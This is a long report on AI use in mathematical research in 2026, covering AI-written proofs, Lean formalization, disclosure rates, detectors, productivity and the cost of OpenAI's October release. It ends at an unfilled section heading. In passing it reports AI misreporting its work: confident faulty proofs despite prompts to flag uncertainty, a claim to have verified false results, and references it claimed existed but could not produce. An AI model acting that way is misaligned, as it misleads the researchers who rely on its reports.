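A user who gives a model a whole problem may supply only the statement and have no idea how a proof would go. The model often returns what looks like a complete proof even when it has failed to solve the problem. In the Open Proof Corpus, models that could not solve a problem tended to produce a faulty proof, even if the prompt had asked them to indicate uncertainty.

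Repeated attempts help if there is a way to pick out the good ones. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 26% of the time with one attempt and 47% of the time when a selection method chose the best of eight. Another approach is a loop in which the model writes a proof, a separate step checks it for errors, and the model revises. Henkel cites an October 2025 study in which models scored about 30% on Olympiad problems on their own and over 85% in such a loop. These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the results show how much a model's performance depends on the setup around it, which a user with a single chat window doesn't have.

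In many projects, AI's contribution falls somewhere between proving a lemma and solving a whole problem. A comment under the blog post *HEP-TH and AI* describes a 62-page geometry preprint that constructs counterexamples, in every dimension above 3, to a well-known conjecture about curved spaces. The preprint discloses significant use of AI for brainstorming, raising objections, checking computations and finding literature. None of these tasks is writing the proof, but together they could have shaped most of it, and a reader can't tell from the list whether they did.

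### Formalizing and drafting

To formalize a result, the user gives an AI system a finished proof and gets back Lean code. The errors that Lean doesn't catch are usually in the statement of the result. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean when a and b are natural numbers, and an AI system could return a valid disproof of a claim the user didn't intend. Experts therefore have to vet the statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

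Until the middle of 2026, autoformalization often went wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, a Meta paper in May presented formal versions of 26 textbooks, but these versions turned out to be full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the formalization had worked. By 9 November, the company could do this in 30 hours.

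Formalizing a proof can also reveal mistakes in it. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is tens of thousands of pages long, and reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

Users give the AI notes, partial proofs or a rough argument, and it returns a draft that looks like a paper. Henkel's rule is that authors should have verified the text and made it their own by the time they submit it. But they can easily skip this step, because the prose is just as smooth where the mathematics is missing.

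William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he counts at least 12 low-quality, AI-heavy papers among 42 submissions. Half of these were easy to spot. One of the others got good scores from experts who had read the polished first few pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that it had never read its own submission.

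### How many papers acknowledge AI

In the broadest measurement, by Epoch AI, the share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% of math preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so most of the acknowledgments were for something smaller. By comparison, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLMs (Abrishami, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*).

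Use of AI very likely grew between April and August, but the figures can't show by how much, because authors may also have become more willing to mention it as they saw colleagues doing so.

From 14 to 18 September 2026, De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new preprint in the classical analysis and representation theory categories and counted by hand how many included a statement about AI.

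| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 |

De Bie looked at one week of papers in two fields. Of these, 40% acknowledged some use of AI, and 35% acknowledged its use for the mathematics. The 40% is well above Epoch AI's 25% for August, but De Bie's sample is so narrow that the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

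The table limits the range for the share of authors who used AI for their mathematics. Assuming every statement is true, the share is between 35%, if none of the 85 silent papers involved such use, and 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the lower figure is probably an underestimate, which seems right, but the data are consistent with almost any share in between.

De Bie also wrote individually to the authors, asking them to add a statement even if they had not used AI. By the time of the article, 33 had replied, some with AI-generated messages. Several promised to add one when they revised their papers. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used.

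Surveys can reach people whose papers don't mention AI use, though the results depend on who chooses to answer. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 227 of 268 graduate students and postdocs answered a question about which tasks they use AI for. Most of those who skipped it used AI very little.

### Why disclosure undercounts use

*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay from the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, points out that nobody rewards a paper for disclosing AI use, while a sceptical referee might hold the disclosure against it. Even colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it to others hesitate to acknowledge it in writing. They worry more that readers will take "AI helped with the details" to mean "AI had the ideas" than that readers will doubt the proof.

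The essay describes disclosing AI use as a coordination problem. If everyone did it, it would be as routine as citing software. Until then, those who disclose first take a risk that later authors won't have to, so each author has a reason to wait.

Mathematicians have never listed everything that helped them. They don't normally mention a useful conversation over coffee or the software they used to check a calculation. An author who thinks of AI in the same way may leave it out without meaning to hide anything.

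In science as a whole, disclosure has been much rarer. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University studied more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that explicitly disclosed using AI writing tools. They estimated that about one in 40 of the papers that seemed to have used such tools disclosed it. Epoch AI's figure for mathematics is far higher, but it covers a single recent month and any kind of AI use, so the difference doesn't prove that mathematicians are more honest.

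A disclosure statement can also be too vague to be useful. SODA required authors to disclose AI use, and Kretschmer found that only a few of the well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be helpful. "We used AI for proofreading" might mean that a model corrected the English or that it found a flaw in the main theorem. As publishers begin to require statements, the share of papers disclosing AI use could rise even if nobody changes how they work.

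### Why text detectors do poorly on mathematics

AI-text detectors are an unreliable way to find undisclosed use of AI in mathematics, because they test the writing rather than the mathematics. A detector may flag a paper whose author did all the mathematics alone and had a model polish the English, but there is nothing to detect if someone gets a lemma from ChatGPT and writes it up in their own words.

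Mathematical papers are also difficult text for AI detectors. unslop (2026), which makes a free detector of AI-written text, ran it on 12,750 preprints from ten groups of fields. It set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Over the 12 months to July 2026, the detector flagged 65% of computer science papers and 0.7% of mathematics papers, or about two of the roughly 300 in the mathematics sample.

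unslop itself cautions against reading this as a sign that mathematicians don't use AI. Once the software has removed the equations and references, a mathematics paper has little prose left, and that prose is unlike the scientific English on which unslop trained the detector. Human mathematicians also write in stock phrases, such as "it suffices to show that". A low score could mean that few mathematicians draft with AI or that the detector can't recognize it when they do.

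Another method avoids judging individual papers and estimates the share of AI-assisted writing in a whole collection. Suppose a certain word appears in a fraction h of papers written without AI and a fraction m of papers written with it. If a fraction α of all papers used AI, the word will appear in a fraction

$$f = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{f-h}{m-h}.$$

If h is 1%, m is 11% and the word now appears in 3% of papers, then α is 20%. But if the word was becoming more fashionable anyway and would have reached 2% without AI, α is only about 11%. Nobody can observe what h would be today if language models had never come out, however much data they collect. According to a September 2026 study of astronomy papers, quoted in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), every estimate of this type therefore rests on a model of the missing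 baseline.

The methods give widely different estimates. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024 as whole collections. Their estimate for mathematics was up to 9%, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*. That is more than ten times the share unslop's detector found in papers from up to two years later, when the tools were much better and far more widely used. For astronomy, the September 2026 study concluded that more than half of recent papers had help from a language model, while unslop flagged 11% of astrophysics papers.

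## How much faster does AI make a mathematician's work?

Mathematicians give very different estimates of the time AI saves them. In August 2026, Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan estimated in *Large Language Models in Math* that the gain in his own research was no more than about 15% (Pixton, 2026). That summer The Decoder quoted Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, who had spent a full day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken weeks. In the autumn survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, some graduate students and postdocs wrote that AI slowed them down.

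Most of these reports can be true together. Saha described routine tasks, while Pixton estimated the effect on all of his research. But the reports are all impressions, and software developers have turned out to be poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

### Pixton's 15%

AI saves Pixton time on several technical tasks. It writes code for examples that are too messy to work out by hand, and he has to check the results only as carefully as he would if he had written the code himself. It turns plain-language notes into slides and diagrams. It also finds papers that keyword searches would probably miss. In 2025 he suspected that any connected network should have a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the network's number of spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop, so a triangle has three, one for each side you can leave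 out. An AI search quickly got him very close to what he wanted.

These jobs never took up much of his time, so doing them faster makes little difference. The main limit on his research is how well he understands the mathematics, and that depends largely on how long he has spent thinking about it, alone or with other mathematicians.

AI gives him less help with understanding. He finds that its explanations of papers are either bloated with unimportant details or so short that they become wrong or meaningless. It is better at checking whether he has missed something simple, such as an easy counterexample or a standard argument. But he first has to write out a self-contained question, which can involve a lot of specialized setup, and then wait up to three hours for a serious answer, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break. Often writing the question down clears up his confusion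 and he no longer needs the AI.

A long AI proof can take more time to check and fix than it saves. Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested, and it returned a claimed proof with four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation that he had not made. The other three relied on believable lemmas, with arguments that were very sketchy or wrong. Pixton cared about the statement, so he spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them. He eventually gave up and replaced all three steps with a better argument of his own. In hindsight, he thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

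Pixton expects other people's experience to differ a lot from his, partly because many of his problems have no fixed statement to prove or disprove. He also thinks that in 2026 some of his conversations with AI began to improve his understanding, if only slightly.

### Why a large speed-up can have a small effect

Suppose that AI affects a share p of someone's working time and makes that part s times faster. Work that used to take one week now takes (1 − p) + p/s weeks, so

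$$\text{overall gain} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding, formatting and searching take up 20% of the week and AI makes them ten times faster, a week's work takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 weeks, so the mathematician works 1.22 times as fast overall. Even if those tasks took no time, the figure would be only 1.25, because the other 80% would take as long as before.

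| Share of time affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

A mathematician would see a 15% gain if AI instantly did the tasks that take up 13% of their time, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. Pixton doesn't say how he divides his time, but five hours of technical tasks seems plausible for a pure mathematician. His low estimate is therefore compatible with AI being extremely fast at everything he uses it for.

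The same limit applies in software. Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of software development work and calculates that doubling its speed would improve the whole process by at most 15% to 25%.

Saha's report gives a rough value for s, a tenfold speed-up from two working weeks to one day, but none for p. If such routine work used to take a fifth of Saha's time, the overall gain would be 22%, and if it took half, 82%. The share may well be large, since Saha described "increasingly playing the role of conductor, rather than doubling up as the whole orchestra".

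Amdahl's law also leaves out the extra work AI creates. If writing prompts, waiting and checking answers add a fraction v of the original time, the total becomes (1 − p) + p/s + v. In the example above, AI saves 18% of the week, so someone who spends more than that on the extra work ends up slower than before. The few days Pixton spent on the three bad lemmas count as part of v.

*The AI Research Assistant*, a February 2026 case study, reports that AI saved hours or days of tedious algebra in one project, provided that the setup was correct and a person verified the results. But the AI often made plausible errors, such as a wrong sign or index, and sometimes claimed to have verified results that were false. When it got stuck, it tended to keep going in the same unproductive direction.

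### Richer papers, stronger results and more projects

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao when AI would make him twice as productive. Tao replied that the papers he now writes would take five times as long without AI, but that AI wouldn't save much time if he wrote one of his 2020 papers again. He still solved the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper, while AI had sped up secondary tasks such as making plots, gathering numerical evidence and searching the literature.

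An example with invented numbers shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a paper in 2020 took 100 hours, 80 for the core argument and 20 for secondary tasks. If AI makes the secondary tasks 20 times faster, the same paper now takes 81 hours, which is 1.23 times faster overall. But because plots and calculations now take so little time, the author adds many more of them, and the secondary tasks would now take 420 hours by hand. With AI, this richer paper takes 80 + 21 = 101 hours. Without AI, it would take 500. AI makes the author about five times faster at producing this new kind of paper, but each one takes about as long as a paper did in 2020.

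Tao's fivefold figure overstates the time he saves, because he would not have written such rich papers without AI. He said he used to describe in words what he now plots. The richer papers may be more useful to readers, but counting hours can't show how much more.

AI also changes which ideas people try. According to OpenAI's account of a conference that month, Tao could test "crazier things" because he no longer had to spend hours finding out whether an idea failed immediately. Most of these ideas presumably still fail, but trying more of them could lead to better results without shortening any one project.

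AI sometimes helps a mathematician prove a stronger theorem. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes a paper that its author was already revising in October 2025. The paper proved an upper and a lower bound on an unknown quantity. Such a result is stronger when the bounds are closer together, so proving that a number is between 5 and 6 is better than proving that it is between 3 and 10. The author pasted the existing proofs into GPT-5 Pro and asked for better bounds. Each reply took up to 25 minutes, and the author then checked it carefully. The AI's suggestions helped the author improve both bounds. Measuring only how long the revision took would miss this improvement and might make the AI's help look like a delay.

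AI can also let people work on more projects at once. One survey respondent credited it with both this and faster progress. While a model works on one question for three hours, its user can work on another, and so may finish more papers in a year even if each paper takes as long as before.

### When AI looks for the proof

Both Pixton's estimate and Tao's March remarks assume that the mathematician does the central part of the work. If AI also takes over the search for a proof, p can become much larger. Suppose that technical tasks take 20% of someone's time and looking for proofs takes another 50%. Making all of this ten times faster gives an overall gain of

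$$\frac{1}{0.3 + 0.07} \approx 2.7.$$

The remaining 30% now limits further progress. Even if AI did the other tasks instantly, the gain could not exceed 3.3.

By the spring there were reports of AI saving time on the proofs themselves. Quanta Magazine wrote in April that mathematicians were using it to discover and prove results in a day that would once have taken weeks or months. The three-week paper that Kearns and Roth described for Amazon Science is an earlier example, though they supplied the outline of its proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) took days to go from an open conjecture to a proof checked in Lean. Gemini wrote the proof, which needed no corrections, and other AI tools translated it into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. A person supervised the work and made sure the formal statements meant what they should.

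In May, Timothy Gowers, a British Fields medallist, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems in number theory. It significantly improved a known bound in under two hours, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. Gowers judged the work to be doctoral level and said his own mathematical contribution was zero. Later, GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved a problem on its first attempt after Gowers had spent considerable time on it.

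These are all successes, and people are less likely to write up the afternoon they lost to a useless proof. To estimate the average benefit, suppose that a problem takes T hours by hand, that asking AI and checking its answer takes c hours, and that the answer is right with probability h. If you try AI first and do the work yourself when it fails, the average time is

$$c + (1-h)\,T,$$

so AI saves time only when c is less than hT. For a problem that takes 100 hours, a success rate of 50% would justify up to 50 hours of asking and checking, but a success rate of 2% would justify only two.

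In March, Tao said that in systematic studies of Erdős problems, AI's success rate on any given problem was 1% or 2%. Models have improved a lot since then, and rates vary widely between kinds of problem, but a low rate would explain why Pixton might not try to verify a long AI proof. He usually reads the beginning of an attempt in case it contains a useful observation, which keeps c small. Automatic checking in Lean can also reduce c, although the user may still want to understand the proof.

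For Pixton, a proof that he doesn't understand leaves much of the work undone. In a September post, Tao (2026) made the related point that when AI goes straight to the stated goal, people miss the insights, collaborations and new questions they would have found on a slower route. Someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true gets the full saving, but someone who wants to learn why it is true may have to spend some of the saved hours studying the answer.

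### Tao's later statements

Tao reported much larger time savings later in 2026, but on different tasks. In June he wrote about a project to put numerical estimates from number theory into Lean. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes AI completing almost every task he posted within hours. A few weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks.

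The weeks include time when nobody was working on a task. If a task waited ten days for a volunteer, who then spent six hours on it over the following weekend, an AI that finished it in three hours would cut the time to completion from nearly two weeks to an afternoon and save the volunteer six hours of work. Both savings matter, but only the six hours belong in an estimate of how much faster a person works.

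In his August essay, Tao assumed that AI would become capable of research-level work and asked what mathematicians should want from research. By October, Tao (2026) was saying in *Math 2.0* that anyone with enough computing power and access to the best models could solve many open problems in a relatively short time, often without special expertise, but that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive computing effort. That month he also told Graeme Green, in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, that AI could speed up the solution of other open problems but could give answers without any understanding of where they came from.

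He gives no new figure for his own working time in these later statements. His remark that AI had hardly sped up the core of his work dates from March and may not have been his view in December.

### From an hour to several weeks

The survey's free responses, mostly written before OpenAI's October release, describe some very large gains on individual tasks. One early-career mathematician wrote that the proof of a lemma might once have taken a few days and could now take an hour. Another had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. A third, who writes a lot of code, estimated that AI made coding dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but said it often produced so much unnecessary code that they could not review it all.

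Some of the time saved comes from not having to wait for other people. One respondent could understand papers much faster because AI usually answered questions that would otherwise have waited for a meeting with an adviser. Another got stuck less often because AI constantly suggested ideas, but had missed some obvious observations that weren't among the suggestions. This respondent found it hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after being given five.

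Others lost time. AI gave one respondent code with syntax that didn't exist and repeated its inaccurate definitions when questioned. This respondent often found it quicker to consult professors, books and online forums than to verify AI's answers. Another respondent tested AI on a small lemma. It was right that the lemma was true, but its proof was faulty and it could not produce the references it claimed existed.

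AI can slow down people who aren't using it. One respondent needed to understand a new AI-generated paper before continuing with a project, but could not understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly, and the respondent's project had been stalled for several weeks. The authors may have saved time by using AI, but they passed some of the work on to the respondent. Adding up individual speed-ups would therefore overstate the gain for mathematics as a whole.

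Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the free responses, which came from people who had volunteered to answer. The responses are good evidence that all these things happen, but they can't show how common each is.

### How well people judge their own speed

The best-known test of such impressions comes from software. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Willison reported that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

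The trial provides little evidence of how fast people work with the tools of late 2026, because the developers knew their projects well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the models of early 2025 were far weaker. But it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. An error that large could mean that Pixton's 15% gain was actually a loss, but it is too small to account for Saha's report of doing weeks of work in a day, provided that the estimate of how long the work used to take is roughly right.

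METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but did not get a reliable answer. By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that many developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefited most were the most likely to stay away, the trial would understate AI's benefit. In the raw data, developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, with wide margins of error. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against treating the 18% as a finding. METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted by Birchtree).

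In May, METR (2026) published a survey asking people how AI had changed the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. Value can rise because people do better or different work, so these figures don't contradict the trial. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. An early look at people's public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

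### The missing trial of mathematicians

No published controlled trial appears to compare how fast mathematicians work with and without AI. The available evidence is mostly case reports. For instance, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that helped researchers solve open problems and find overlooked references in early tests. Such cases show that a system can be useful, but not how long the researchers would have needed without it.

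A trial would be difficult to run. A problem is easier to solve the second time, so researchers would have to randomly assign different problems to be solved with or without AI and compare the average times. Problems that look equally hard can take very different amounts of time. If times typically varied by a factor of two in either direction, a simple comparison would need nearly 400 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain, but far fewer to detect a tenfold gain.

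A trial could practically test short lemmas in such numbers, but it would leave out the months of thinking that Pixton considers his main bottleneck. A trial of whole research projects would include that thinking, but it would take years, and the models would change several times before it ended. Tao said in March that AI's main effect on his papers was to add work he would otherwise not have done, and a trial with tasks fixed in advance would also exclude much of that work.

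## What does an AI-generated result cost to produce?

An average result in OpenAI's October 2026 release took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the high-end version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. But the model failed on most of the problems OpenAI gave it. If you include the failures, a complete solution to an open problem cost something like $1,700 to $17,000.

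These amounts pay only for finding a proof. Checking and understanding it cost extra, mostly in mathematicians' time.

### The release of 6 October 2026

The results came from an unreleased model that OpenAI began training on 28 August. The model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in early September. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On the evening of 6 October, OpenAI put a much larger collection on the code-sharing site GitHub.

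News reports gave different totals. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) counted more than 350 findings, while Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) described nearly 400 results in more than 700 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported 722 papers in 372 groups, which explains the difference. There are about two papers for each result, so anyone who credits the model with more than 700 solutions is probably counting papers. Some counts give 719 papers, probably because OpenAI removed three over a sign error within two days.

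OpenAI described 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions. Another 100 or so settle special cases, and the remaining 37 or so make some other kind of progress. A partial result can still be a major theorem. For instance, the release includes a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. The full conjecture concerns how small a set can be, in any dimension, if it contains a line segment in every direction.

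Almost every one of OpenAI's results came from one prompt to one agent, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, nobody corrected the model or suggested a better approach while it worked on those results.

OpenAI said that its proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of Riemann's strip did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean the proof needed far more than three hours. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". The average is therefore a poor guide to what the most valuable result cost.

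### What OpenAI disclosed

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians, published its advice to AI companies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. For every result, AGMAI wants companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. For a large release, it also wants to know how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve.

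OpenAI had consulted the group and followed some of this advice. It published the approximate number of problems attempted, but gave prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results and described the model only as internal. It also gave the average compute in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, not in dollars.

OpenAI did not explain how it selected the problems, as Henry Wilton complained. If the company picked problems that its model seemed likely to solve, mathematicians who ran the same model on their own problems would have to pay for more failed attempts for each solution.

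### From one attempt to one solution

The hit rate is the share of attempted problems that a system solves. If each attempt costs c and the hit rate is h, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{h}.$$

OpenAI got about 234 full solutions from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 5.9%, or about one per 17 attempts. Each full solution took an average of 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, each would have cost $1,700 to $17,000, and all 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million.

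The cost of an attempt is very uncertain. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours of thinking takes 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In September, OpenAI charged about $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time. At that price, an attempt would cost $50 to $1,000. But the October model had no public price, and running it may cost OpenAI less than a customer would pay.

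The calculation also assumes that the model tried each problem once and that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. OpenAI's three-hour figure is for results, and a failed attempt might end early or run until it reaches a time limit. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Standard attempts per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 17 | $1,700–$17,000 |
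| Special cases also count as solutions | 12 | $1,200–$12,000 |
| Failures cost half as much | 9 | $900–$9,000 |
| Failures cost twice as much | 33 | $3,300–$33,000 |
| Three attempts per problem, on average | 51 | $5,100–$51,000 |

The choice of problems could affect the cost more than any of these factors. Leech and colleagues cite a hit rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. At that rate, a solution would take only about two attempts and cost $220 to $2,200.

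None of these figures is the price of solving a particular problem. Suppose the model can reliably solve 5.9% of the 4,000 problems and has no chance with the others. Spending more on reruns of the unsolved problems would then produce nothing. If it instead has a 5.9% chance of solving each problem on every run, a second run on the unsolved problems would solve about 220 more. The October totals are consistent with both possibilities. The truth is probably in between, so each further run would yield fewer solutions for the same money.

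In August, OpenAI had put the cost of its ten results that month much lower, at roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions. That apparently covers all ten, or $200 each. OpenAI used the prices for Sol, but an early version of a different model, Astra, had done the work. The figure also seems to leave out any problems the model failed to solve. At October's success rate, $200 per attempt would become $3,400 per solution. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, at a further cost not included in the $2,000.

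### Earlier hit rates

A year before the October release, failures made up an even larger part of the cost. In late 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a Gemini-based system on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. They reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that the system had settled 13 of them, eight by finding solutions already in the literature. The success rate was therefore 1.9% overall but 0.7% for new solutions, or one for every 140 attempts.

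Tao's March 2026 estimate of a 1% or 2% success rate was similar, and means 50 to 100 attempts per solution. At such rates, even attempts that cost $10 each add up to $500 or more per solution, not counting the work of reading the failed ones.

AI systems did much better on the unpublished research problems of First Proof. Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that OpenAI solved five of the ten problems in the first round in February. According to a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, all the models combined solved perhaps eight but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

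Scientific American reported that in the second round of First Proof, six or seven of the ten problems received an essentially correct answer from at least one of four systems. If every system tried every problem, they made 40 attempts, or about six for each problem solved. These problems were known to be solvable because people had already solved them, but some of OpenAI's 4,000 open problems may be beyond any current method.

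### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI took a far more expensive approach to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a group of 10,000 agents that finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, they would have done about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

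OpenAI reported that the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. That is at least 6,500 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens the agents used, including those on other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The share for Navier–Stokes is about $6.5 million, several times the $1 million prize.

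The agents used the other 170 billion tokens on the remaining Millennium problems and a few other important ones. As with the October release, the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution should include at least some of the money spent on the problems the agents failed to solve.

OpenAI launched this effort on 1 September, partly because it had heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. Learning that a problem is solvable might raise a company's chance of success from 1% to 20%, which could justify a budget 20 times as large. Willison wondered whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead to millions of dollars in spending.

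### Energy use

OpenAI's October announcement gives no energy figure, so any estimate relies heavily on assumptions. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. If such a query produces 500 tokens and the October model uses the same energy per token, an attempt of 1 to 20 million tokens would use 0.7 to 14 kilowatt-hours, and the 17 attempts behind a full solution would use 12 to 230. The Navier–Stokes proof would have used nearly 90,000 kilowatt-hours, about what eight American homes use in a year.

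A larger model could use many times more energy per token, but the price of an attempt suggests an upper limit. If OpenAI spent the whole $100 to $1,000 on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an attempt would use 1,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The real figure must be far lower, because the price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

### Compared with a year of a postdoc's work

Suppose a postdoc costs a university $100,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At the October rates, the same money would buy between 6 and 59 full solutions to established open problems, and few postdocs, if any, solve six in a year.

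But the university could not choose which problems it got solutions to. If it cared about one particular question, it might spend the whole $100,000 and get nothing. A postdoc might also fail, but could notice along the way that a different question was more interesting, or prove a weaker result that others could use. Pixton's three bad lemmas led him to a better argument because he spent days trying to understand them.

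Postdocs also teach, referee papers, give talks and answer colleagues' questions. They learn during the year, and some will spend decades passing on what they learned. Nobody learns from a batch of AI proofs without studying it, and the university would have to pay for that time too.

Collas (2026) calls proofs the "residue" of mathematical work. On this view, people investigate a question and leave a proof behind, and others rebuild a shared understanding by working through it. AI is pushing the cost of producing proofs towards zero, but the understanding still needs funding. This argument is strongest where understanding is the goal. An engineer who only needs to know whether an algorithm always works may find a proof sufficient.

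A university can also use both AI and a postdoc on some problems. Even a $1,000 AI attempt costs 1% as much as the postdoc, who could read the result and decide whether to continue.

### What users pay and who lacks access

Most individual users pay a flat subscription instead of a price per token. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month when it launched in December 2024. Subscribers did not have the October model that month. With access to it and no usage limits, a subscriber could in principle have got a full solution for $200 or less, since an average one took 51 hours of thinking, which is well under a month.

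For someone who takes home $2,000 a month, $200 is a tenth of their income. By August, OpenAI had announced a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. That removes the cost for those who get a place, but it doesn't cover models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. When the October results came out, outside mathematicians couldn't buy access to the model behind them, even with grant money.

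AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. Capucci (2026) welcomed the request and highlighted the group's view that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access. OpenAI replied in its October announcement that such tests help it develop better tools for science and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

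According to TechSpot, some mathematicians doubted they could build on the October results without the model. They can still read an AI-generated proof and use its methods, as they did after OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. But people with the model can try hundreds of follow-up questions in the time it takes everyone else to read the paper.

First Proof's second round accepted only publicly available models, because its organizers wanted to provide a public service. This limited the entrants to ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups. The results show what systems available to mathematicians could do, but they may understate what AI companies could do internally.

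In Proofs and Prompts, Wilton also objected to the way companies profit from these models. Mathematicians had made their papers free to read, and the models learned to reason from those papers. Wilton called it a "basic financial injustice" that this free work had helped create hugely valuable products.

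## What does it take to check and understand an AI-generated proof?

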